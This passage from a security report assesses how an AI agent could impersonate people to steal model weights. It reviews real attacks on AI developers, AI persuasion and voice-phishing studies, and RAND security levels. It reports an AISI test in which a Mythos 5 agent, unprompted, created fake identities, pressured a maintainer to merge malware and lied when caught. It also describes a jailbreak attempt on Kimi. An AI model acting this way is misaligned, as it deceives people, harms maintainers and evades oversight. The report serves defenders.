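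The tests below need permission from the company and consent from the employees whose accounts the testers use. The help desk should know that such tests happen, but not when.

| Gap | Closing control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Help-desk reset | A check through a separate channel with no exceptions; replacement in person for accounts that could lead to weights | An authorised caller poses as a consenting employee and asks for a reset. Count the resets granted. |
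| Recovery by email | Central login for every application; no reset links by email | A tester with access to a volunteer's mailbox tries to reset the password for each application. |
| New key or device | A touch of an existing key, on a managed computer | A tester with an open session on a volunteer's account tries to add a key. |
| Weaker login | Removal of codes, push approvals and app-specific passwords | A volunteer tries every alternative on each login page, then tries to create an app-specific password. |
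| Device code | A block for everyone outside a short list of devices | A volunteer approves a tester's code. Check whether the tester receives a working session. |
| App consent | Approval by an administrator before anyone can connect an app | A volunteer tries to connect a harmless app that nobody has reviewed. |
| Stolen session | Tokens tied to one computer; a new key touch for sensitive actions | A tester copies a volunteer's token to an unmanaged computer. Record what opens and how long the security team takes to respond. |

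## Attacks on AI developers so far

Few attacks on AI developers are publicly known, and none led to a reported theft of model weights. Attackers seem to have used a phone call to get into one of Google's systems, but that system held only business contact details. The intruders who got furthest into OpenAI came in through software that the company used, so they didn't have to deceive its employees.

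| Date | Target | Deception | Furthest point reported | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | A few OpenAI employees | Emails from a supposed ChatGPT user | Blocked at work addresses; outcome at personal addresses not stated | The group used ChatGPT, but not necessarily for these emails |
| June 2025 | Google | Phone calls from supposed IT support | Business contact details in a Salesforce system | Not established |
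| November 2025 | Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier | Phishing texts to Mixpanel's staff | Names and email addresses of OpenAI customers | Not established |
| February and July 2026 | AI policy experts outside the developers | Emails in the names of an Anthropic employee and others | No loss reported | Not established |
| March 2026 | Users of the Axios software package, including OpenAI | Not explained by OpenAI | Malicious code ran in the process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps | Not established |
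| May 2026 | Users of the TanStack software packages, including OpenAI and Mistral AI | None, according to TanStack | Some credentials from OpenAI's code repositories | Not established |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, tested by outside researchers | None | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and private code | Claude wrote the code that exploited the first flaw |

### Phishing emails to OpenAI's staff

In May 2024, someone posing as a ChatGPT user emailed a small number of OpenAI employees and asked for help. The attached file would have displayed a list of apparent ChatGPT errors while installing SugarGh0st, a program that gives the sender control of the computer. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) attributes the emails to a suspected China-based group of that name.

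The security company Proofpoint had already described such a campaign in May without naming the target. According to its *Security Brief*, the emails appeared to go to fewer than ten people, all directly connected to one leading American AI organisation. OpenAI's and Proofpoint's accounts almost certainly describe the same campaign, because the month, the malware and the name of the attached file all match, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email.

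OpenAI learned of the attack from another organisation's security team. It contacted the employees and found that its controls had already stopped the emails to their work addresses. The attackers had also written to personal addresses, and OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone opened those messages. A company's email filter doesn't cover personal mailboxes, which employees may well read on a work computer, so the developer also needs to block unapproved programs on that computer.

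These emails were probably easier to filter than the personalised ones in the university experiments. They came from a free email account and carried malware that researchers at Cisco had documented six months earlier. The Braunschweig emails contained only a harmless link, and nearly all of them got through.

The campaign was also small enough to fail by chance. If nine employees had received the email and each had a 10% chance of opening the file, the chance that nobody opened it would have been 39%.

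Proofpoint thinks the group probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. The sender asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel", so the attackers may have contacted the first recipients mainly to reach engineers. Proofpoint also notes that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May about American plans to limit Chinese access to the technology. The malicious files first appeared that day, so the attackers had probably prepared them before the report came out.

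OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that shared infrastructure with a phishing campaign against its staff. The accounts' users mostly asked for help with code and software vulnerabilities, but they also asked for variations on a job recruitment message and for themes that would interest government employees. OpenAI doesn't say that ChatGPT wrote the email sent to its staff. It judged that its models gave the group behind the campaign nothing that wasn't available from public sources.

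OpenAI could see these requests only because the attackers used its product. If they had used an open-weight model, investigators would have had only the emails and the malware.

### A phone call and Google's customer records

In August 2025 Google disclosed that attackers had copied data in June from one of its systems on Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. Google attributed the breach to a group it calls UNC6040, whose callers pose as IT support and typically persuade an employee to connect the company's Salesforce account to an app the group controls. The attackers had access for a short time and took contact details for small and medium-sized businesses. Google described the details as basic and largely public.

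The Google breach is the closest public example of voice phishing working against an AI developer. Google has required hardware security keys since 2017, and its own analysts published a warning about the callers in the month of the breach. Google did not explain exactly what its employee did. If the callers used their usual method, they tricked the employee into authorizing a malicious app, which is called consent phishing. Security keys don't prevent this, but requiring administrators to approve new apps does.

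A cloned voice would have helped the attackers little, as with the passkey calls of 2026. The account they reached gave access only to sales records. The case is evidence that a caller can deceive staff at a well-protected developer, but it is almost no evidence of how close such a caller would get to the model weights.

### An Anthropic employee's name as a disguise

Attackers have also impersonated AI developers' staff to deceive other people. In February 2026, a China-aligned espionage group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. The group asked for feedback on the military use of Claude, a subject of public debate, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026).

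Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), which calls the group TA419, focuses on further campaigns in July. By then the group was using other names, including that of Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office. The first emails invited people to join an AI policy committee that didn't exist or to contribute to a Senate committee's report, and contained no malicious link. Those who replied received a link to a relay page that imitated Microsoft's OneDrive.

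This approach gives an email filter little to examine at first, and only people who have already shown interest see the attackers' website. The phishing experiments put the link in the first email, so their click rates don't measure how well a conversation works. A language model could carry on many such conversations at once.

The fake page displayed an imitation browser window inside the real one, with a Microsoft login form. The imitation window could show any web address, so an employee who carefully checked the address could still be fooled. A hardware security key would have stopped the login.

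*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, reports fewer than ten targets in a handful of organisations. Reuters identified one of them, the former White House official Alex Engler. He thought the email in Parker's name felt "slightly, nebulously off", asked others in the field and discovered that the sender was an impostor. Parker knew of only one other person who had received a suspicious message in her name.

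Neither Reuters nor Help Net Security reports that anyone lost an account or that the group used AI to write its emails. Proofpoint links the group to China through its malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets. The Chinese government has long denied carrying out such espionage.

These reports contain no evidence that TA419 got into Anthropic's systems or tried to. The danger to a developer is indirect. Policy experts write to developers' staff, so an attacker who took over an expert's mailbox could continue an existing conversation with an Anthropic employee from the expert's own address. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring the same login protection for policy staff as for engineers. It can also give outsiders a simple way to check whether a message came from one of its employees, and count the impersonations outsiders report.

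### Entry through suppliers

An attacker can also deceive a supplier's employees without contacting the developer's staff. In November 2025, attackers sent phishing texts to employees of Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse visits to its website for programmers. The attackers exported data that included OpenAI customers' names and email addresses. OpenAI said that the attackers had not entered its own systems, and it stopped using Mixpanel. The data gave the attackers no logins, but a list of people with OpenAI accounts is useful for phishing them.

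Attackers can gain much deeper access through software suppliers. Programmers build on open-source packages, which their tools download automatically from public registries such as npm. If an attacker gets malicious code into a popular package, it can run on the computers of everyone who installs that version.

On 31 March 2026, attackers who had taken over the npm account of one of Axios's lead maintainers released malicious versions of the package, which programs use to send web requests. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group. CPO Magazine reports that the malicious versions were available for about three hours. In that time, an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of them.

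The compromised process had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. A thief with this certificate could make malicious software look like a genuine OpenAI program, which would help with phishing both the public and OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malicious code probably did not obtain the certificate, because of the order and timing of the steps in the process. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway, asked all its Mac users to update, and found no sign of misuse.

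OpenAI traced its exposure to a mistake in its own settings. The process used a label that can point to different code over time instead of naming a fixed version, and it set no minimum age for new packages. Any minimum longer than three hours would have kept the malicious version out.

OpenAI's post doesn't explain how the attackers took over the maintainer's account, so it is unclear from the post whether the attack began with deception. If it did, the person deceived was not an OpenAI employee, and OpenAI's training and login rules could not have helped.

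Six weeks later, a similar attack went further. A criminal group called TeamPCP put credential-stealing code into TanStack, a collection of packages for building web applications. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attack affected two employees' computers. The attackers then copied "limited credential material" from some of the internal code repositories those employees could access. These repositories also held the certificates for signing OpenAI's apps.

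OpenAI isolated the computers and accounts, ended their sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. After the Axios attack, which it had announced 33 days earlier, OpenAI had begun to install protections, including a minimum age for packages, but these two computers had not yet received them. A developer that introduces such a control should track how many computers still lack it, starting with those that can reach sensitive code.

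Nobody seems to have been deceived at the start of the TanStack attack. TanStack told The Hacker News that no maintainer was phished and that nobody stole a token from a maintainer's account. The attackers got their code into the project's automated release system and took its publishing token as the system created it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* also traces the malicious packages to TanStack's own release system, which means they carried the correct publisher's name.

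The French developer Mistral AI was another victim. The attackers released malicious versions of Mistral's software packages, and the company said the attack had affected one developer's computer. TeamPCP offered to sell what it described as about 5 GB of Mistral's internal source code for $25,000. Mistral found no evidence of a breach of its infrastructure. The true loss is uncertain because TeamPCP had a reason to exaggerate it and Mistral had a reason to play it down.

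According to the security company Hunt.io, the malware in the Mistral packages collected the keys engineers use to log in to remote machines, along with credentials for Amazon's cloud service. The theft of such credentials from an AI developer could be very serious, depending on which machines they give access to. OpenAI hasn't published what kind of credentials it lost, but says it found no sign that anyone used them.

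Malware can do the same damage however it reaches a computer, so an impostor who had persuaded the same two OpenAI employees to run a similar program could have reached the same repositories. The TanStack case is therefore evidence of what an AI developer could lose when an employee runs malware, but not of how easily employees are deceived.

### The takeover of OpenAI employees' accounts

On 18 September 2026, the security firm Hacktron announced that it had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes Hacktron as saying that on 25 July its researchers combined two critical flaws to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. They were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. None of the published steps required deceiving an employee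 or getting one to do anything.

Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* describes how researchers uploaded a malicious profile picture to OpenAI's public discussion forum and used a flaw in the image-processing software to run their own code on the forum's server. They found session tokens there, and a second flaw, in OpenAI's login system, let them use the tokens to open employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. Through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, they connected to the company's private code and proposed a harmless change to prove they had access.

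The researchers say they then stopped and didn't study or download the code. OpenAI fixed the flaw within about 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*. A spokesperson said OpenAI had narrowed what the forum's login tokens could do and revoked the affected ones. This supports Hacktron's explanation of how the accounts were exposed, although the spokesperson didn't mention the private code in the quoted statement.

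The researchers used Claude to find and exploit the flaw in the forum, and carried out the rest of the attack by hand. CNA reports that they first tried Claude Opus 4.8 but couldn't get its exploit to work consistently. Claude Opus 5 produced a working one in about three hours. The researchers had an authorised version with fewer restrictions on cyber work. A skilled team carried out the attack with help from a strong model, so the attack doesn't show that an agent could have broken in alone.

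Neither phishing training nor hardware security keys would have stopped this attack, because the researchers took tokens from a server after employees had logged in. The second flaw could also have made phishing more valuable, because until OpenAI narrowed the permissions, an attacker could have used a stolen forum token to reach private code. An employee might reasonably think a public forum login is worth little. A developer can check for this flaw by taking a volunteer's token from each minor service and recording every other system that accepts it.

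### What the public record leaves out

These cases became public for reasons that had little to do with their seriousness. After the Axios and TanStack attacks, OpenAI needed its Mac users to update their apps. Hacktron wanted to publicise its research, and Proofpoint sells protection against the kind of campaign it reports. If an impostor obtained one employee's login and quietly read internal documents, the developer might not notice. Even if it did, it might have no customers to warn, and outsiders might never find out.

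Most of the cases concern OpenAI. Attackers may target it more often, or it may disclose more attacks than its rivals. The smaller number of recorded cases at Anthropic, Meta and xAI is not evidence that their employees are harder to deceive.

Almost all public information about what the attackers took comes from the victims' own statements. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI said it had "confirmed" that only limited credentials were taken from its repositories. It said only that its analysis had not identified any misuse of them, which could also be true if its logs were incomplete. OpenAI hired outside investigators after both supplier attacks, but its posts summarise the findings in the company's own words. In both posts, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of a compromise of its intellectual property, which presumably includes model weights, though neither post mentions them.

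The use of AI is even harder to establish. An email's text rarely proves who or what wrote it, and in the SweetSpecter case OpenAI learned from its own records that the group had used ChatGPT. Some attacks marked "not established" in the table may therefore have used AI.

No one can calculate a success rate from the public cases, because developers don't publish how many attempts they face. Their security teams hold at least some of those numbers, and an assessor can ask for them. For each attempt, a developer's log should record how many employees the attacker contacted, whether the contact came through work or personal accounts, how far the attack got and how the developer learned of it.

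Suppose a developer's log lists 200 targeted attempts in a year, none of which gave the attacker a working session. If the log is complete and the attempts are independent, the true success rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. That figure would apply only to attackers like those who tried that year. The log may also be incomplete, since OpenAI learned about the May 2024 emails only through an outside tip.

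## How much of the work an AI agent can do alone

A criminal service in Mexico already automates scam calls with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so even a weak agent can do part of an impersonation campaign. It is harder to automate choosing the right employee, keeping up false identities for days, and using a stolen login before the company cancels it. In the best-documented case of an agent trying to deceive a real person without a human's help, the agent failed even though it ran on one of the strongest models available.

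| Task | Has an agent done it without a human? | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Researching a named person and writing to them | Yes, in experiments | Open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion weights |
| Choosing whom to deceive | Yes, in a test that went wrong | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Holding a text conversation | Yes, with paid volunteers | Leading closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Phoning people | Yes, in role play; criminal services also offer it, with a human able to step in | GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini |
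| Keeping accounts and infrastructure | For a few days at most | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Using the access won | Partly, in simulated networks with no defenders | Closed models and the open-weight GLM-5.2 |

### Finding targets and writing to them

Small models can already research a named person and write to them, as the email experiments showed. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people recruited online rated emails that language models had written from public social media data. They found these less suspicious than real spear-phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The ratings show that the emails looked plausible, but not that anyone would have acted on them.

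In the email experiments, the researchers chose the targets and sent the messages themselves. An agent trying to steal model weights would have to work out which employees could help it get access, and staff pages and research papers rarely show that. If it guesses wrong, the recipient may report the email.

### What Claude Code did for a phone fraudster

In *Operation ASTERIX* (August 2026), the security company Rapid7 described a server that a fraudster had left open to the internet. It held about 885,000 phone numbers, fake versions of cryptocurrency wallet apps and logs of the fraudster's sessions with AI tools. The fraudster had used Claude Code to clean up a list of more than 100,000 Polish phone numbers and to run scripts that checked which belonged to customers of a cryptocurrency exchange. When the exchange limited the checks, the fraudster asked Claude for another way to make them.

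The logs show Claude preparing a list of 100,000 people to phone, but not calling them. Humans probably did the talking. One control panel recorded 20 look-ups of potential victims and six phishing emails in about two weeks, which fits operators who handled each call themselves. The server also had software that dialled numbers automatically, but Rapid7 recovered no call logs.

The human operator also set the goal, gave Claude its tasks and decided what to do when it refused. Claude declined to help disguise one of the malicious programs, so the operator switched to Moonshot's model Kimi K2.7 and tried to override its safeguards with a long prompt written for Claude. The recovered files don't show whether Kimi complied.

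The case provides good evidence that an AI tool can save a criminal hours of clerical and programming work, but little evidence about whether an agent could run the fraud alone. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes a similar division of labour, in which an attacker used Claude Code and an agent framework called OpenClaw to troubleshoot and coordinate the theft of credentials through a software flaw.

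Refusals and monitoring slow attackers down when they use a hosted model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company disrupted malicious uses of Claude, including scams and fraud, between December 2025 and August 2026. A model provider could not have cut off an agent running an open-weight model on the attacker's own hardware.

### Persuasion by text

Most phishing experiments test a single message, but an agent could also talk to an employee for days before asking for anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models are very good at such conversations, although it tested them on politics and charity. The study included four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. It is a preprint from June 2026, which the researchers later revised to add a follow-up survey from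 September.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were chatting with. The models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and had prepared for about eight hours.

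In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than a control group that had chatted with a model about a neutral topic. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more.

The models' lead seems to come from how much information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the length and speed of human replies, the models' lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

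An agent posing as a colleague would have to accept the same limits, because few colleagues answer a message instantly with 300 words. Participants also found the slower models more human-like. The more relevant result for impersonation is therefore the tie, in which models working at a human pace persuaded people about as well as coached champions did.

However, success at raising donations is not evidence that a model could obtain credentials. The donors risked at most £1, which the researchers had just given them, and the money went to a real charity. They had also signed up for a paid conversation. An employee who gives away a login breaks a rule and may do the company serious harm. Hackenburg and colleagues list the low stakes and the willing participants as limitations.

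The two requests also call for different kinds of persuasion. A donor has to believe the charity does good, and facts about its work can help persuade them, but an employee usually wants to cooperate with the IT department and only has to believe the message comes from it. The participants and their partners were strangers, so no model had to pass as someone the other person knew.

A smaller finding in the study, more worrying for an employer, is that people barely noticed when their partner told them something false. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and feeling that the partner had lied was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Employees can check a claim about their own company more easily than one about public policy, but they have to stop to do it.

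### Automated phone calls

An AI agent that makes phone calls usually combines a program that transcribes what the person says, a language model that writes a reply, and a program that reads the reply aloud. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built such a system around GPT-4-Turbo and had it phone 240 volunteers without human help. The volunteers played employees of a fictional company who had both sensitive and harmless information.

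The system obtained sensitive information from 52% of the volunteers. The rate was 77% among those given no warning about phone scams and 33% among those given the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. The volunteers had no real secrets to protect, and Figueiredo and colleagues say the rates can't be applied directly to the real world. The gap between the groups is more useful because it suggests that warnings help but leave many people vulnerable.

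GPT-4-Turbo was far less capable than the best open-weight models of late 2026, so a weaker agent can easily hold a phone conversation with a cooperative listener.

In a newer and larger study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) used recordings and transcripts instead of live calls. They asked 4,100 American adults how they would respond to one of several scams. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The figure reached 36% when the caller claimed to be a relative in distress, but a call from an IT desk has little of the same emotional force.

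The best synthetic voices were about as persuasive as human ones. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger today is that automation is cheap. They estimate that scam calls lose money if the callers earn American wages, but that several of the AI systems could make a profit. That calculation matters less when the target is model weights, which are valuable enough to justify paying a human caller, and more when an agent is acting on its own and may have no human to make the calls.

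Criminals already sell AI agents that handle voice phishing calls. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, a platform that sells for $4,000 plus 10% of the profits. Its voice agent follows a script with ten sections, so one person can run a campaign without trained callers. According to Help Net Security's *AI platform ATHR makes voice phishing a one-person job*, that person can watch the calls and send each victim to a fake page that matches the conversation.

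The Mexican service, Balonx Sistema, is the clearest evidence that such calls don't need a very capable model. The security company Group-IB found that it sells subscriptions for attacks on customers of more than 20 financial institutions. OffSeq's *Balonx Sistema* reports that the service's calling module uses GPT-4o-mini with a commercial synthetic voice. The service has harvested the credentials of more than 1,100 victims since October 2025, but it also uses fake pages and malicious Android software, so that total doesn't show how many people the calls deceived. Human operators can take over if the AI runs into difficulty, according to KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks*.

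Security professionals have also tested AI voice agents by having them call people who weren't expecting it. IT Brew (2024) reports that two experienced human callers competed against an AI system at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2024. One of the system's builders writes in KnowBe4's *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing* that none of the people it called showed any hesitancy, but KnowBe4 has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells training against such calls. DEF CON has since held a contest only for AI callers, and DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice* gives the winners' account of it.

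In *Vishing At Scale*, listed as a ONE Conference talk, a tester who had made more than a thousand scam calls for clients compared those calls with automated calls to large companies and government bodies. The tester called the comparison "not a controlled academic study". Accounts like this make it hard to dismiss AI callers as just a laboratory result, but they don't provide a dependable success rate.

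An AI developer can measure how often an AI calling agent succeeds by having an open-weight one phone its staff, including the help desk, in an authorised test. The test should count completed actions, such as a credential reset or a code read aloud, and record each time a human had to step in to keep the call going. Requiring staff to call back on a known number before acting works against AI callers as well as human ones.

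### Fake identities in a UK government test

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive real people during a cyber test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), although nobody had told it to. The agents in the test had to solve challenges on simulated networks, and AISI had given them internet access to download tools. AISI ran the challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

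In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. A GitHub user then publicly identified the malware. According to The Record, the agent rewrote the code's history, said it had included the malicious part by accident and arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look independent. The maintainer still refused to approve the code.

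The agent also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. This matters to AI developers because their engineers use such tools heavily. An engineer who doubts a stranger's file might still ask a coding assistant to inspect it, and the assistant might follow instructions hidden inside. Engineers should open such files only in an isolated environment with no credentials, as one suspicious member of the public did in this case.

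The agent did several tasks that humans had done for the fraudster on Rapid7's server. It chose whom to deceive, opened the accounts and changed its story when someone caught it. It was less good at staying hidden. AISI's security team noticed the activity three days after the unauthorised actions began, because the agent had used the anonymity network Tor. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

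AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. This is unusual for a closed model but close to normal for an open-weight one, because anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The missing filters are therefore no reason to expect a weaker agent to behave better.

A better reason for doubt is that one strong model, Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions. Its agents acted without authorisation in 9 of their 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. But the test measured whether agents resorted to deception, not how well each model could deceive if asked. A weaker agent told to impersonate someone might attempt the same steps.

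Some of the runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. These doubts make it harder to estimate how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, but the runs still show that the agent can open accounts and invent supporters.

The maintainer's refusal is encouraging for AI developers because the code review worked regardless of who had sent the code. But AISI warns that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance. AI developers can do the same by judging a requested action on its merits, regardless of how many people seem to support it. They should count endorsements only from employees who have logged in with their own keys.

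### Using the access

Once an agent has a working session, it has to explore the company's systems, find more credentials and avoid detection. Criminals already use AI for parts of this work, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes a case study of coding agents used in data extortion. AISI's tests on a simulated company network are a better guide to what an agent can do alone, although the network had no active defenders. In those tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an older closed model.

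The agent also has to be quick. GuidePoint Security's *Bird Watching* describes human callers who already use relay pages to capture session tokens while the employee is still on the phone. An automated agent could start using a token within seconds, at any hour and on several accounts at once. This speed doesn't require a strong model, since an ordinary script can register a new device or copy a folder, but deciding what to do in an unfamiliar network is much harder.

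### The arithmetic of volume

Suppose an agent emails 50 employees, each of whom has a 10% chance of clicking and a 10% chance of reporting the email to the security team, independently of the others. The chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, and the chance of at least one report is the same.

An agent that needs to stay unnoticed should write to far fewer people. Assume that each recipient clicks (10%), reports the email (10%) or does nothing (80%). Among n recipients, the chance of at least one click and no report is

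0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ.

The agent's chance of success peaks at about 27% with six recipients, but this counts a click as success. If only 0.8% of recipients lose a credential, as the earlier figures suggested, the formula becomes 0.9ⁿ − 0.892ⁿ, which peaks at about 3% with nine recipients. At a company that accepts only hardware keys, a stolen password wouldn't let the agent log in.

These calculations treat employees' clicks as independent, but they aren't, because everyone who gets the same message sees the same mistakes. Suppose half of an agent's stories get a 20% click rate and the other half get no clicks. The average is still 10%, but an email to 50 people has only a 50% chance of producing a click, because half the time the story fails with everybody. An agent can recover some of the lost chance by giving people different stories, which also makes the emails harder to link to each other.

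Conversation between employees usually helps the defence. Someone may ask a colleague about a strange message instead of just deleting it, and two people who received the same story will realise that it wasn't sent to only one of them. Alex Engler found out about the fake White House email by asking others in his field. Conversation can also help the attacker if an employee who has fallen for the story assures a colleague that it is genuine. A developer can reduce that risk with a shared channel where the security team answers such questions itself.

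An employee's report of a phishing message is useful only if the company acts on it in time. If clicks and reports arrive at the same rate, the first click comes before the first report half the time, and the attacker can then act until the security team responds. Cloudflare's team was unusually fast and still needed eight minutes to warn all staff. An agent that acts within seconds could do a lot in that time.

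The developer should therefore measure how long a stolen session keeps working after the first report, including at night. It can shorten that time by automatically suspending the sessions of everyone who visited the reported page. After a false alarm, those employees would spend a few minutes logging back in with their security keys.

### Whether repetition favours the weaker agent

A weaker agent may be able to make up for its lack of skill by trying repeatedly. An email costs a few cents and a successful automated call about a dollar, so the agent can afford thousands of failures. It doesn't get tired, and it can wait months between attempts. Francia and colleagues point out that workload and time pressure affect how people respond to phishing, so an employee who rejects a message on a quiet day may accept a similar one during a product launch.

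However, the agent has few people worth deceiving. If 40 employees can help it reach the weights, it will run out of new targets long before it runs out of money. At the rates used above, a developer would receive about 12 reports for every credential it lost. Each report could reveal a false name, web address or story that the agent can't safely use again. Repeated attempts also help little if the same few employees always believe such messages and the rest never do.

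Patience helps an attacker more at companies that handle each report separately. An agent that contacts one person a month through personal phones and private email may never create a pattern that anyone notices. The security team can counter this by accepting reports about personal accounts and comparing reports over a year. It should also search for related messages that nobody reported.

Repeated attempts seem less likely to work against the few employees who work closely with the model weights, provided the developer does this work and requires hardware keys. They should work better against suppliers, contractors and staff with ordinary access, who are more numerous and less likely to discuss suspicious messages with the security team. A weak agent would have a better chance starting with these people, but it would then need more steps to reach the weights.

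### Where a weaker agent falls short

Weaker AI agents come closest to matching stronger ones at researching named people, writing short messages and making scripted calls. Small or old models already do all three well enough to deceive some people, and a stronger model can't improve much on a request that an employee already believes. The human expert outperformed small models in the Braunschweig experiment, which suggests that better writing can still make phishing more effective, but current open-weight models may already have closed much of that gap.

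Using an open-weight model instead of a closed one probably weakens an agent more in a long conversation with a suspicious employee. A scripted agent can repeat its story or change the subject, but it may contradict itself when someone asks about a shared project. The criminal services let a human take over at such moments, which an agent working alone can't do. The persuasion and calling studies don't compare open-weight with closed models on this task, so the size of the difference is unknown.

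The loss should be greatest in work that takes many dependent steps, such as maintaining several false identities or moving through a company's network. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors, it completes 50 steps 61% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 8%. A difference in reliability that would hardly show in a single email can therefore decide whether a long attack works. Real agents can correct some mistakes, but a mistake that alerts the defenders is hard to undo.

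An AI developer can test how much of the work an agent can do alone by running the same authorised exercise with the best open-weight agent and with its own strongest model. The testers should score each task separately and record every time a human has to help. They should also keep the company's defenders active, since defenders may quickly stop an agent that could finish the exercise in an undefended network.

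## From an employee's account to the model weights

An attacker who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's permissions. Few people at an AI developer need to handle the model weights, so the attacker usually has to use the first account to reach one with more permissions, then copy a very large file out of the company unnoticed. Anthropic says none of its employees can access the weights without a second person's approval. People familiar with OpenAI say ordinary accounts there gave employees access to far more than they needed, although OpenAI says it keeps the weights elsewhere.

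### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is probably the most detailed public guide to protecting model weights. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level to stop each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

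| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that matter once an attacker has an account |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access limited by role; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Hardware keys for anything that touches the weights; weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person; no direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff |
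| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | An isolated store, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, except for weights in production use |

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach Security Level 5 (SL5). An agent that picks one developer and targets its staff for months resembles a criminal syndicate more than an opportunist, so SL3 is a sensible minimum against a weaker agent.

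The experts also estimated how often each of 38 attack methods would succeed. One is social engineering, or manipulating people into helping an attack. RAND gives it a 40–60% chance of success for amateurs, 60–80% for opportunistic professionals and more than 80% for every stronger class. No other method scored higher for any class of attacker.

These figures assume a company at SL1, where employees log in with a password and a texted or app-generated code. An attack also counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remain. The scores therefore suggest that deception works well against a company without hardware keys, but they are weak evidence of how often it would lead to theft of the weights.

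SL3 matters for impersonation because an outsider using a compromised account looks like an insider. RAND points out that measures against disloyal employees also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as employees or take over their devices.

### What each account could reach

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes many of the same measures in use at a developer. The table covers a hypothetical developer that applied six of these measures properly. It shows what an attacker could do there with the account of a recruiter, an engineer who works on training code, or an administrator who maintains the systems that hold the weights.

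| Control | Recruiter | Engineer | Weights administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by role | Read job applications, calendars and the staff directory | Read code and research documents, and run models | Request access to the stored weights |
| Managed devices | Nothing from an outside computer | Nothing from an outside computer, but malware on the laptop could act as the engineer | The same, unless weight work requires a separate machine |
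| Two-person authorisation | No right to make a request | Propose a code change that a colleague must approve | Make a request that a colleague must approve |
| Separate network | No connection to the weights | Send inputs to a model and receive its outputs | Enter the protected network for maintenance |
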